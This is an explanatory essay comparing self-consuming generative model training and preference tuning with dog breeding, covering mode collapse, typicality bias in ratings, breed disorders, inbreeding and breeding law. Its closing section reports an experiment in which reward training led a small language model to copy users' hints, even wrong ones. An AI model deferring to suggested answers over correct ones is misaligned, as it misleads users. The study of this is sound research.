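According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, most earlier work assumes that whoever chooses the outputs has a single taste that never changes. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that choosing for several tastes at once can prevent the collapse.

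The analysis also assumes a perfect learner, which has unlimited picks to learn from and reproduces their proportions exactly. It therefore never loses a kind of picture by accident, and never produces a kind that was missing from the first model. Real networks do both, with accidental losses reducing variety and new kinds adding to it.

No fresh data enters between rounds. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed real photographs back into the training data for the CIFAR-10 runs, the classes kept roughly equal shares.

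The airplane collapse therefore happens when people's preferences are the only thing changing the model between rounds. Whether it happens in a working system depends on how strong those preferences are compared with everything else that changes the model.

### Telling selection from drift

Models retrained on earlier models' output can lose variety even when nobody selects among the outputs. In the simplest case Gilestro studied, each model learns only from a sample of its predecessor's output, and the loss comes entirely from drift. The same decay formula applies as for a herd, with n training examples in place of n gene copies.

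He also ran the loop on a real image network. At first the network drew thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. In each generation he trained a fresh copy of the network only on digits that the previous copy had drawn. After fifteen generations, a separate classifier could find only one of the thirty kinds, and the drawings had become one blurred shape.

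Nobody chose outputs by preference in that experiment, so its result is not evidence against breeding by taste. If a model narrows after being retrained on preferred outputs, that does not by itself show that preference caused the narrowing.

Batch size is one of three things that help separate the causes, because larger batches reduce drift but not selection. In the two-kinds example with no picking, a loop that trains on twenty pictures per round loses about 40% of its heterozygosity in ten rounds, while one that trains on a thousand loses 1%. The 60% preference removes about 61% in ten rounds even if batch size is unlimited.

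The direction of change is another clue to whether picking caused the loss. If many teams ran the loop without picking, familiar pictures would take over in some runs and unfamiliar ones in others, and the average share of each would stay at 50%. With picking, familiar pictures would gain in nearly all runs. The most direct test is a control run that keeps the same number of outputs but chooses them at random.

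By these standards, drift cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results. A sample of 2,500 images would lose only about 0.4% of its heterozygosity to drift in ten rounds, and Ferbach and colleagues report that three independent runs gave similar curves. The network's own biases could still have contributed, because they would also shift every run in the same direction.

Gilestro's digit network had such a bias, because each copy exaggerated whatever was already common. He reproduced the effect in his simple model by adding a setting that sharpens the probabilities at each copying step. Sharpening favors common items, as a chooser who prefers them would, so the network's thirty-to-one collapse combines drift with something that resembles selection. His sequence generators had the opposite bias. They gave some probability to items absent from their training data, which acted like mutation and slowed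 the loss.

Drift can also eliminate a rare kind of output that people prefer. Suppose one output in a thousand is of such a kind, and it wins 60% of its pairings. A batch of 2,500 picks will contain about three of them on average, but about one batch in twenty will contain none. If that happens, selection can't restore the kind unless the learner reinvents it.

### A taste for the typical

The 60% win rate assumed so far for the familiar kind is only an illustration, but there is evidence that people who rate text do tend to prefer the familiar.

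*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of the ratings that companies use to tune language models. The study found that raters tended to prefer answers that an untuned model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives were equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and traces part of the loss of variety in tuned models to the ratings, so a better training algorithm would not remove all of it.

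A taste for the typical is worse for variety than a taste for airplanes, because whatever is already common gains from being common. The effect is easiest to see in the usual form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then adjust the generator to score well on it, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

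(original probability) × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose several answers are equally good and the raters' only remaining preference is for typical ones, so that reward = α × log(original probability). The tuned probability is then proportional to the original probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Because that power is greater than 1, tuning shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If two equally good answers began at 60% and 40% and α equals β, the tuned model gives them 69% and 31%. If the penalty β is a quarter as strong, it gives them 88% and 12%. Gilestro found the same sharpening in his digit network, but here people's ratings cause it.

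Collecting more ratings would not help. Skobelev and colleagues note that a reward model that imitates the raters perfectly will also imitate their bias.

### Image models tuned to preferences

Ferbach and colleagues show that RLHF is closely related to repeated rounds of selection like those in breeding. After a model is retrained for t rounds on outputs picked from very many candidates, each output's share is proportional to its original share times e^(t × reward). This is the RLHF formula with β = 1/t, where β sets how strongly the tuned model is tied to the original. More rounds correspond to a weaker tie, so experiments on preference tuning are relevant to curated retraining even though they usually involve only one tuning run.

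*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a test of how such tuning affects variety. It has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among faces, artistic styles, arrangements of objects, and tone (brightness, contrast and colour saturation). Most prompts name the feature the image should have, such as the Rococo style of painting.

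They tuned FLUX, a widely used image model, in several ways to score well on HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human choices between images. The last row of the table shows their own method, D²-Align, which first corrects some of the reward model's biases.

| Version of FLUX | Tuning steps | Reward score | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Range of styles | Variety of layout | Variety of tone |
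|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | none | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 20 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two versions with the highest reward scores lost variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of its range of styles and more than half its variety of tone. Because the prompts asked for particular styles, this is closer to genetic erosion than to uniformity. A model that produces glossy portraits by default has become uniform, but it has lost Rococo, for practical purposes, only if it can't produce that style even on request.

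SRPO became more varied on three of the four measures, but its reward score ended slightly below the untuned model's, so it is weak evidence that a model can be tuned to fit a preference without losing variety. D²-Align is better evidence because it had a higher reward score than the untuned model and more variety on every measure. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the loss of variety comes from flaws in the reward model, which favours smooth, glossy images. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for minimalism, and the reward model gave a high score to an oily, overworked picture that a person scored low.

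That explanation is plausible, but the comparison has a confounder. The two versions that narrowed were tuned for 300 steps, and the two that mostly did not were tuned for 20. Steps aren't equivalent across methods, but the theory predicts more narrowing with more optimisation, so D²-Align might give quite different results after 300 steps. The experiment also used a model of people's taste throughout, so its results don't show how much of the loss came from real human preferences and how much from a poor imitation of them.

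Results for text are mixed too. According to Skobelev and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference on general instruction-following tasks. Preference tuning often makes a model's outputs less varied, but how much depends on the task and the method.

### Models that are too varied

Further training does not automatically narrow a model's answers either. Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match, which is 1 − H, and divided it by the same chance for people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more uniform than people's.

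They tested four small language models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, that had already had some training to follow instructions. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, both Gemma models were again more uniform than human programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied.

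They then trained the models further on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio came within 10% of the human level on every survey. On the programming problems, the models that had been too uniform became more varied, and the ones that had been too varied became less so. But training on small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level. The model that started near that level on the surveys first became much too uniform, with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, and then recovered.

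In a separate experiment, they trained thousands of tiny models from scratch on an artificial language whose exact probabilities they knew. The models trained on the fewest examples produced more varied output than the language itself. An undertrained model hasn't learned which options to rule out, so it spreads its guesses widely and can produce things that no example contained. This has no real counterpart in herds, because a small herd cannot have more gene variants than its parents carried, apart from the occasional mutation.

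Such variety isn't always useful. In the programming test, a model's programs only had to be valid code, while the human programs had all solved the problem, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from wrong answers.

These findings don't contradict the result about taste, because the models learned to imitate people's answers in the proportions people gave them, without anyone selecting the answers they preferred. They do rule out the simpler warning that any model that learns from a finite sample must become narrower. Gilestro's sequence generators lost variety but kept adding spurious kinds, and these results show that such additions can outweigh the losses.

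### Choosing a picture and choosing a collection

Suppose someone compares two images and picks the brighter one. Her choice shows which of those two she prefers, but she was never asked whether she wants every image to be bright. Retraining on her choice still pushes the model toward making all future images a little brighter.

Her choices between single images can be a poor guide to which collection she would prefer. Suppose she values a collection at 0.1 times its share of bright images plus 0.25 times its heterozygosity. Her ideal collection is 60% bright, with a value of 0.18. An even mix of bright and dark is worth 0.175, and an entirely bright collection is worth only 0.10. But when she compares two single images, she can't take the collection's variety into account, so she tends to pick the bright one. Over enough rounds, the loop gives her the all-bright collection, which leaves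 her worse off than if she had never been asked to choose, even though she made no mistake in any comparison.

The same numbers can also result from disagreement. Bright images might win 60% of pairings because everyone slightly prefers them, or because 60% of people always pick bright and 40% always pick dark. Retraining would produce the same mix of images in both cases. After ten rounds, the 40% would find what they like in only 11% of the output.

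Chen and colleagues have some direct evidence that people choose differently when they judge the variety of a set than when they compare single images. They showed twenty raters sets of images from the five versions of FLUX and asked which version best reflected the variety in the prompts and avoided repetition. For tone, the raters chose the untuned model 26.7% of the time. They chose DanceGRPO 10.3% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%, and both of these versions had been tuned on a model of people's choices between single images.

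Users may take a long time to notice the loss of variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short commentary, observes that preference tuning often makes the default output look better, and that the loss is visible only across many outputs. Someone who asks for one picture gets a good one and has no reason to complain.

A dog show judge is in much the same position as a person comparing images. She gives the ribbon to the best dog in the ring, which may be a sound decision about those dogs, but the effect on the breed depends on which sires the owners then use. If the owners of a hundred bitches use twenty different sires, the effective population size (Ne) is about 67. If they all use the winner, it is about four. The judge did not choose that outcome, and she might well object if asked whether one dog should father the whole next generation.

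## Breed standards and inherited disorders in dogs

A win at a dog show affects a whole breed because of rules that breeders adopted in the nineteenth century. Before then, most people bred dogs for a job such as herding or hunting, and would mate two good workers even if they looked quite different.

In 1859, organisers in Newcastle upon Tyne held what historians usually count as the first modern dog show, for pointers and setters. To give judges a shared basis for comparing dogs, enthusiasts wrote breed standards, which describe the ideal appearance of each breed. The Kennel Club, founded in London in 1873, soon began to publish a stud book, or register of pedigrees. Clubs later closed their registers, so that a puppy belonged to a breed only if both its parents did.

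Breeders favoured the traits listed in the standard and chose males that had won prizes. The closed register kept out new gene variants, so breeders could no longer do what the Dutch tomato breeders did and replace lost variation through outside crosses.

According to the Supreme Court of Norway's judgment *HR-2023-1901-A* (2023), the British Kennel Club is responsible for the standards of both the English bulldog and the Cavalier King Charles spaniel. Norwegian breeders of these dogs therefore select for much the same looks as British breeders do.

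Premise 2 of the breeder's warning is that selection by taste carries unseen harmful traits along with the ones people chose. *Selective sweep of >8 Mb on chromosome 26 in the Boxer genome* lists three ways this can happen in dogs. The variant people favour may itself be harmful, a harmful variant may sit close to a favoured one on the chromosome, or a harmful variant may spread by chance while few dogs are breeding. These need different remedies, so a case of each is useful.

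### Short muzzles and obstructed breathing

Breeders shortened the bulldog's skull, but the soft tissue inside didn't shrink to match. The soft palate is often too long and thick for the space, and the nostrils and windpipe can be too narrow. Vets call the resulting illness brachycephalic (short-headed) obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS. Affected dogs snore, tire quickly and sleep badly. They also overheat easily, because dogs cool themselves by panting. The strain of breathing can make the soft tissue swell, which narrows the airway further.

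Vets grade BOAS from 0 to 3, usually after making the dog trot for three minutes. A dog with grade 1 may snore mildly. With grade 2 it is short of breath after the trot, and with grade 3 it wheezes or snores constantly and may faint. In a 2017 survey of 201 English bulldogs, 51% had grade 2 or 3. In 2022, 18% of more than 700 dogs did. Jane Ladlow, the Cambridge researcher who presented the later figures to the Norwegian court, said breeders had probably brought their better dogs, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

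Dogs with equally short faces can differ a lot in how well they breathe, so breeders can improve breathing somewhat by selecting those that breathe better. But if the breed standard or buyers keep favoring the shortest faces, the two kinds of selection work against each other.

Flat-faced breeds need more veterinary care in general. In *Effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health in dog breeds*, Bannasch, Famula and colleagues (2021) compared breeds using records, mostly from Sweden, held by the insurer Agria. They counted visits for illness or injury, excluding routine check-ups. The median across 14 flat-faced breeds was 1,829 visits per 10,000 dog-years, 21% higher than the median of 1,508 across 148 other breeds.

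The flat-faced breeds were also more inbred, but the effect of inbreeding that Bannasch and colleagues estimated in the other breeds would account for less than a tenth of the gap. The flat-faced breeds were also much lighter, and lighter breeds usually need less care.

In Cavaliers, the joints between the skull bones close too early, and the brain is as large as that of a dog twice the weight. Part of the brain pushes out towards the spine, which is called Chiari-like malformation. The malformation can disrupt the flow of fluid and create cavities in the spinal cord, a condition called syringomyelia. Some dogs with these conditions cry out in their sleep, or constantly scratch at an itch that has no cause in the skin. In a Dutch survey of 1,020 Cavaliers intended for breeding, all had the malformation and 39% had syringomyelia, though many showed no symptoms.

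Genetic variety would not prevent this kind of harm. Breeders who always chose the flattest faces could start with thousands of unrelated dogs, use hundreds of sires, and still produce animals that struggle to breathe. The harm is also audible, since anyone can hear a bulldog snore, though not everyone recognises the noise as a symptom.

### Dalmatian spots and the urate defect

Most dogs convert uric acid, a waste product, into a substance that dissolves easily in urine. Dalmatians excrete much of their uric acid unchanged, and it can form stones that block the urinary tract. A blockage can kill the dog, and vets sometimes have to remove the stones surgically.

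In *Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog*, Bannasch, Safra and colleagues (2008) traced the defect to a mutation in a gene whose protein carries uric acid into cells. All 247 Dalmatians they tested had two copies of the mutation, and none of 378 dogs from 58 other breeds had any. However, they also found it in four bulldogs and Black Russian terriers that had already formed stones.

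Breeding for spots probably explains why every Dalmatian has the urate defect. At least three genes shape the coat. One makes it white, one adds spots, and another affects spot size. Breeding results suggest that the gene for spot size is very close to the one for uric acid. Parents pass on DNA in long blocks, so breeders who chose puppies with the most distinctive spots would often have chosen the urate defect too. This is called hitchhiking, in which an unselected trait becomes more common because it is inherited along with a selected one.

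Nobody observed this happening, however, and Bannasch and colleagues call it only probable. *Frequency of five disease-causing genetic mutations in a large mixed-breed dog population* lists about twenty breeds in which the mutation occurs, including German shepherds and Labradors, so it can survive in a breed without selection for spots. Chance could also have eliminated the last normal copy from a small closed breed. But hitchhiking explains more easily why a mutation uncommon in most other breeds became universal in this one.

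In 1973, the geneticist Robert Schaible mated a Dalmatian with a pointer, which had two normal copies of the gene. He then bred the descendants back to Dalmatians. Each backcross halves the average share of pointer DNA, from 50% in the first litter to about 3% in the fifth generation. The defect is recessive, so a single normal copy prevents it. About half the puppies in each backcross inherit that copy, and a urine test can identify them. When two of these dogs mate, some of their puppies inherit two normal copies and cannot pass on the defect.

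Dalmatian breeders took much longer to accept the dogs than Schaible took to produce them. The American Kennel Club registered two of the descendants in 1981 but stopped accepting their offspring after members of the Dalmatian Club of America objected. It finally admitted the line in 2011. *The challenges of pedigree dog health* confirms that the registered descendants meet the breed standard. Breeders could therefore have had the spots without the defect decades earlier, and the main obstacle was the rule about ancestry.

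### Popular sires and closed registers

When owners all want puppies from the same champions, a breed is in much the same position as the herd with one bull. By the same formula, 5 sires and 500 dams have an effective population size (Ne) of 4 × 5 × 500 ÷ (5 + 500), or about 20. Doubling the number of dams makes almost no difference, because Ne cannot exceed four times the number of sires. Using ten sires instead of five raises Ne to about 39. With an Ne of 20, a breed loses 2.5% of its heterozygosity per generation and more than a fifth in ten generations. The formula assumes that the five sires father similar numbers of puppies, so the loss would be faster if one sire fathered far more than the others.

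Real breeds often have a small effective population size (Ne) too. In *Population Structure and Inbreeding From Pedigree Analysis of Purebred Dogs*, Calboli and colleagues (2008) studied ten breeds registered with the British Kennel Club, some with many thousands of living members, and estimated an Ne between 40 and 80 for eight of them.

A popular sire can also spread an inherited disease before anyone knows that he carries it. Suppose five sires father equal shares of a breed's puppies, and one of them has a single copy of a harmful recessive variant that no other dog carries. Half of his puppies inherit it, so 10% of all puppies are carriers, but they are all healthy. If these puppies later mate at random, about one in 400 of their offspring has two copies and becomes ill, and by then the sire may have fathered hundreds of dogs. If breeders mate his sons with his daughters to preserve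 his looks, the rate in those litters is one in 16.

Geneticists measure inbreeding with a coefficient, F, which is the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestral copy. It is 0.0625 for the offspring of first cousins, 0.125 for half-siblings and 0.25 for full siblings. If a harmful recessive variant makes up a share q of gene copies, the expected share of animals with two copies is

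q² + Fq(1 − q)

If a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene, then without inbreeding about one animal in 10,000 will inherit two copies of it, compared with about one in 390 when the inbreeding coefficient (F) is 0.25. Across closed breeds descended from the same stock, the higher rate is an average. Most breeds will have lost the variant and a few will have a lot of it, which helps explain why different breeds are known for different diseases.

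Breeders who calculate the inbreeding coefficient (F) from a pedigree may badly underestimate it, because a pedigree usually covers only recent ancestors. Bannasch and colleagues (2021) report that F comes out five to ten times too low when the pedigree is incomplete. They used DNA tests from 49,378 dogs and found an average F of 0.249 across 227 breeds, with only 12 breeds below 0.10. The typical pedigree dog is therefore about as inbred as the puppy of a brother and sister, even if its own parents were only distantly related on paper.

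### Inbreeding and the need for veterinary care

Inbreeding depression is the decline in health or fertility that often follows inbreeding. Bannasch and colleagues looked for it by comparing the DNA results with insurance records for 162 of the breeds.

| Average inbreeding in the breed (F) | Breeds | Care events per 10,000 dog-years | Compared with mixed-breed dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | 11 | 1,282 | 1% more |
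| 0.125 to 0.25 | 66 | 1,537 | 22% more |
| Above 0.25 | 85 | 1,626 | 29% more |

These figures probably overstate the importance of inbreeding, because the three groups also differ in other ways. Bannasch and colleagues left out the flat-faced breeds and built a statistical model that accounts for body weight. For a 30 kg dog, raising F from zero to 0.40 increases the predicted number of care events by 10%. A 60 kg dog has 37% more predicted events than a 5 kg dog with the same level of inbreeding. Breeding for great size seems to do more damage than inbreeding, at least by this measure.

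Some breeds don't fit the pattern. Border terriers, basenjis, collies and English setters are highly inbred but need relatively little care, while Pomeranians and Malinois are less inbred and need a lot. Purging may explain why some inbred breeds are healthy. Inbreeding exposes harmful recessive variants by pairing them up, and if the affected dogs die or do not breed, the variants become rarer.

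The study used averages for whole breeds, and many of the dogs in the DNA sample were not the ones in the insurance records. It therefore can't show that a more inbred collie is less healthy than a less inbred one. Studies within a single breed are harder because nearly all the dogs are inbred, but a study of golden retrievers found that more inbred dogs had smaller litters.

Experiments on mice suggest the effect could be much larger. In one that Bannasch and colleagues cite, mice with an F of 0.25 had 57% lower fitness than mice with no inbreeding. The dogs' inbreeding built up more slowly, which gave selection more time to remove harmful variants. Care events are also a poor measure of fitness, since they don't count puppies that were never born.

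The same study, however, found low inbreeding in Danish-Swedish farmdogs, Mudis and Koolies, all of which have a recognisable type. Breeders can therefore keep a consistent appearance without making the rest of the genome uniform, as long as they draw on enough parents.

### Harmful variants in dogs, wolves and Cavaliers

DNA comparisons can show whether dogs carry more harmful variants than their ancestors did, or only inherit two copies of the same variants more often. In *Bottlenecks and selective sweeps during domestication have increased deleterious genetic variation in dogs*, Marsden and colleagues (2016) compared 90 complete genomes from breed dogs, village dogs and grey wolves, and estimated that dogs carry 2–3% more harmful variants than wolves.

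Marsden and colleagues attribute the increase in harmful variants in dogs mainly to population bottlenecks, not recent inbreeding. In small populations, genetic drift outweighs weak selection, so slightly harmful variants can become common. The researchers also found unusually many genes linked to disease in regions of the genome with signs of selective sweeps, as expected if some harmful variants had spread because they were near favored ones. The total increase is small, and much of it may date from long before dog shows began.

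Axelsson, Ljungvall and colleagues (2021), in *The genetic consequences of dog breed formation*, looked for an increase in harmful genetic variants during the formation of modern breeds. They sequenced twenty dogs from each of eight breeds, including Cavaliers, beagles, Labradors and Rottweilers, and examined DNA positions that have hardly changed across a hundred vertebrate species. A newer variant at one of these positions is probably harmful, since evolution has repeatedly removed such changes in other species.

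Cavaliers had the least genetic variation of the eight breeds and carried between 6.4% and 12.5% more of these newer variants than the others. But only the difference from Rottweilers remained significant after Axelsson and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They found no general tendency for breeds with smaller effective populations to carry more harmful variants.

They also checked whether hitchhiking could explain the Cavaliers' extra variants by removing the 5% of the genome that showed signs of recent selection in the breed and counting again. The count hardly changed, so most of the extra variants were not near the genes that breeders had apparently favoured. Premise 2 can be true of the Dalmatian's urate defect even if hitchhiking is a minor cause of harmful variants in general.

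When Axelsson and colleagues counted only variants present in two copies, nearly all the breeds differed, and the differences correlated with each breed's overall loss of genetic variation. The same was true at positions where a change is probably harmless. This suggests that the cause is bottlenecks and drift, which make two copies of any kind of variant more common. Because recessive diseases require two copies, a breed can become sicker even when its dogs carry no more harmful variants in total.

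The most common reason for veterinary care in Cavaliers is a disease of the mitral valve, which separates two chambers of the heart. The valve thickens and begins to leak, and the heart may eventually fail. About half of Cavaliers have the disease by the age of six or seven, and nearly all have it by eleven. Other small breeds also get it, but usually later.

Axelsson and colleagues looked for variants that were very common in Cavaliers, then tested them in dachshunds, which also get the disease, because a variant carried by every Cavalier cannot explain why one Cavalier falls ill before another. Three variants near the heart gene *NEBL* were associated with early disease in dachshunds. One was also associated with lower activity of the gene in the small muscles that hold the valve in place. Mead, Beijerink and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic Variants at the Nebulette Locus*, later tested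 180 Australian Cavaliers and found that variants of the same gene were associated with the severity of the disease.

Mitral valve disease in Cavaliers is not a simple recessive disorder like the Dalmatian's. *Genetic Basis of Myxomatous Mitral Valve Disease in Cavalier King Charles Spaniel* (Lewicki, Górczyńska-Kosiorz and colleagues, 2025) lists several other genes that may contribute. A small founding population and a closed register are the most likely reasons that so many risk variants accumulated in one breed, but nobody has yet shown how much each variant adds to the risk.

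### Pedigree dogs and mixed-breed dogs

Mixed-breed dogs get many diseases about as often as purebred dogs, which suggests that breeding by appearance doesn't cause most disease in dogs. *Prevalence of inherited disorders among mixed-breed and purebred dogs* (Bellumori et al., 2013) used fifteen years of records from a Californian veterinary hospital to compare the rates of 24 inherited disorders in dogs of similar age, sex and weight. Ten disorders, including cataracts and one form of heart disease, were more common in purebred dogs. One, a torn knee ligament, was more common in mixed breeds. The other 13, including hip dysplasia and several cancers, showed no clear difference.

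A larger survey, *Lifetime prevalence of owner-reported medical conditions in the 25 most common dog breeds in the Dog Aging Project pack* (Forsyth and colleagues, 2023), used owners' reports on more than 27,000 American dogs. About 22% of purebred dogs and 21% of mixed-breed dogs had never had a reported medical condition.

These results are compatible with the insurance figures. "Purebred" includes breeds as different as bulldogs and Danish-Swedish farmdogs, so an average across all pedigree dogs can hide serious problems in some breeds. Many disease variants are also older than the breeds, so they occur in mixed-breed dogs too. Donner and colleagues (2018) tested about 100,000 dogs for 152 disease variants. They found that mixed-breed dogs were more likely to carry a common recessive disease variant, while purebred dogs were more likely to have the two copies that put them at risk.

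The surveys count against any claim that pedigree breeding makes dogs unhealthy in general, but they are much weaker evidence about particular breeds. Similar cancer rates in purebred and mixed-breed dogs, for example, don't make grade 3 BOAS any less harmful to a bulldog.

### Why people buy breeds they know to be unhealthy

Breeders can sell flat-faced dogs only because people want them. *Why do people buy dogs with potential welfare problems related to extreme conformation and inherited disease?* (Sandøe et al., 2017) surveyed Danish owners of French bulldogs, Chihuahuas, Cavaliers and Cairn terriers. Cairn terriers were included as a comparison because the breed has no extreme features and no unusual level of disease. Among the 846 owners in the final sample, those with Cairn terriers gave more weight to health when choosing a dog, while those with French bulldogs and Cavaliers gave more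 weight to personality.

Cavalier and Chihuahua owners whose dogs had more health and behaviour problems reported a closer relationship with them. Caring for a sick dog may strengthen the bond, although devoted owners may also notice more problems. French bulldog owners, however, were less likely to want the same breed again if their dogs had many problems.

Some owners don't recognize that their dog is ill. Packer and colleagues (2012) studied dogs at a British veterinary hospital and found that more than half the owners of dogs with BOAS said their dog had no breathing problem. Packer and colleagues (2019) later surveyed 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs. A fifth of the dogs had already had surgery for a problem related to their body shape, yet 71% of owners described their dog's health as very good or the best possible.

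If every pug an owner has met snores, snoring seems normal for a pug. Comparing pugs with longer-faced dogs would reveal the problem, but judges at a breed show never do this. Telling buyers that a breed is unhealthy may therefore have little effect, because they can accept the general warning and still believe their own dog is fine.

### Legal limits on breeding

Norway's Animal Welfare Act requires breeding to promote robust, healthy animals that function well, as Eurogroup for Animals' *Landmark ruling against unethical dog breeding in Norway* explains. The Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals sued the national kennel club, two breed clubs and six breeders under this law. In January 2022, Oslo District Court ruled it unlawful to breed Cavaliers or English bulldogs. That November, an appeal court upheld the ruling on Cavaliers but reversed the one on bulldogs.

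The Supreme Court of Norway reached the same result in October 2023, voting three to two against the breeding of Cavaliers as then practised. The majority relied on the skull and spine conditions, which it found caused serious symptoms in at least 15% of the dogs, so it did not need to decide whether the heart disease would have been enough. An expert witness had said that progress under the British breeding scheme would take decades at its current rate.

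The majority thought crossing Cavaliers with other breeds would be quicker, and the ruling does not necessarily forbid it. The Norwegian Cavalier Club declined to pursue such a project in 2018, but a pilot was later planned for 2023–2024. The dissenting judges thought that the act's general wording was never meant to outlaw long-established breeds, and that any such limits should be set through detailed regulations.

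All five judges allowed bulldog breeding to continue, and the majority relied on the club's programme. From August 2023, the club permitted breeding only from dogs with BOAS grade 0 or 1. The majority said its view could change if severe cases did not soon become rarer. The Norwegian Kennel Club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred* says the required health tests matched its existing rules, so organised breeders would notice no change in practice.

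The European Union has since adopted its first common rules on breeding dogs and cats, in the European Parliament and Council's *The welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026). The rules prohibit mating between parents and offspring, grandparents and grandchildren, siblings, and half-siblings, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU rules target pet microchips, breeding bans, and welfare overhaul*. They also ban breeding for exaggerated traits that create significant health risks. They will exclude dogs with extreme traits from shows, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adopts landmark rules to curb illegal pet trade, irresponsible breeding*. This could weaken the incentive to breed such dogs.

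Euractiv's *Die erste EU-Verordnung zum Wohlergehen von Hunden und Katzen tritt in Kraft* reports that the regulation came into force on 30 August 2026 but will not apply generally until 31 August 2028, with some duties beginning only in 2041. Its effect on muzzles will depend on how the European Commission defines "excessive". The Commission must first consider scientific advice from the European Food Safety Authority. According to EBCD's *New EU rules on the welfare and traceability of dogs and cats* (2026), the authority is due to assess body shape in 2026 and genotypes over the next five years.

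Member states may set stricter rules. An Irish bill that advanced in June 2026 would also ban inbreeding, according to The Irish Times' *Legislation to end Ireland’s reputation as ‘puppy farm capital of Europe’ advances* (2026).

Bans on mating close relatives will prevent the most inbred litters. They will help less in a breed whose average inbreeding coefficient (F) is already 0.25, because two dogs that share no grandparents can still be closely related through older ancestors. A ban on mating half-siblings also doesn't stop one champion from fathering hundreds of litters with different females. Limiting the number of litters per sire would slow the further loss of gene variants, but a breed that has already lost the healthy version of a gene can regain it only from outside the breed, as Dalmatians did through a cross with a pointer.

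## Traits that rise in AI training although nobody chose them

Bulldogs struggle to breathe because breeders wanted short muzzles. The Dalmatian's urate defect probably spread because puppies inherited it along with the spots. Other harmful variants spread by chance when only a few dogs were breeding. AI training has rough counterparts to all three processes, but they are hard to tell apart in a finished model, as they are in a finished breed.

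### The Price equation

George Price published such a formula in 1970. It works for any trait, whether or not anyone is selecting for it. In words, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the trait's covariance with reproductive success, plus the average change in the trait between parent and offspring. In symbols:

change in average s = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait an individual has, ω is its number of offspring divided by the population's average, and Δs is the difference in s between offspring and parent. E is the average over all parents. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

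Suppose a grower has four rose bushes with 2, 4, 6 and 8 thorns on each length of stem, an average of 5. She takes cuttings from the bushes with the best scent, which happen to be the thorniest. The first bush gives no cuttings, the second and third give one each, and the fourth gives two. The covariance is the average of ω × s minus the average of s:

(0 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 6 + 2 × 8) ÷ 4 − 5 = 1.5

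If the cuttings grow exactly like their parents, the average rises from 5 thorns to 6.5, although the grower never thought about thorns. If poor soil gives every new plant one thorn fewer than its parent, the second term is −1 and the average rises by only 0.5.

When the trait is reproductive success itself, the covariance equals the variance in success divided by average success. This is the increase given by the simplest case of Fisher's theorem.

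The equation doesn't show why a trait and success go together. Thorns would increase by the same 1.5 whether the grower liked thorns or picked the bushes blindfolded and happened to choose thorny ones. Repeating the experiment would help rule out luck. To find out whether she likes thorns, someone would have to change only the thorns.

Soubki and colleagues apply the equation to language models by treating each prompt-answer pair as an individual. Here ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The second term is zero for traits visible in the answer itself, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

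In this analogy, a hitchhiker is a trait that the reward does not explicitly target but whose covariance with ω, averaged over training, is not zero. This definition is broader than the one in genetics because it includes traits that rise by chance, which a biologist would attribute to drift.

### A model that learned to follow wrong hints

In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny language model by current standards, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Most prompts also included a hint from a user suggesting one of the four answers. Training rewarded the correct letter, whether or not it matched the hint. The instructions asked for a single letter and left almost no room for written working.

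Each run lasted 100 updates. In each update, the model answered sixteen new questions eight times each, and training made its correct answers more likely and its incorrect ones less likely. Different runs used hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, or no hints, with three runs of each kind.

To measure how much hints influence the model, they gave it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. If the model picks B more often when the hint is B than when the hint is C, the hint has influenced it. A score of 0 means changing the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model always copies the hint.

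The middle column of the table shows how often a model would be right if it guessed among the three letters the hint did not suggest.

| Hints right in training (the score from copying them) | Score from guessing another letter | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Close to none |
| 25% | 25% | Close to none |
| 50% | 17% | The model follows almost all of them |
| 75% | 8% | The model follows almost all of them |
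| 90% | 3% | The model follows almost all of them |

The runs without hints also ended with a score near zero. With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. At 50%, copying succeeds three times as often as guessing another letter, and the model learned to copy so thoroughly that it also followed wrong hints.

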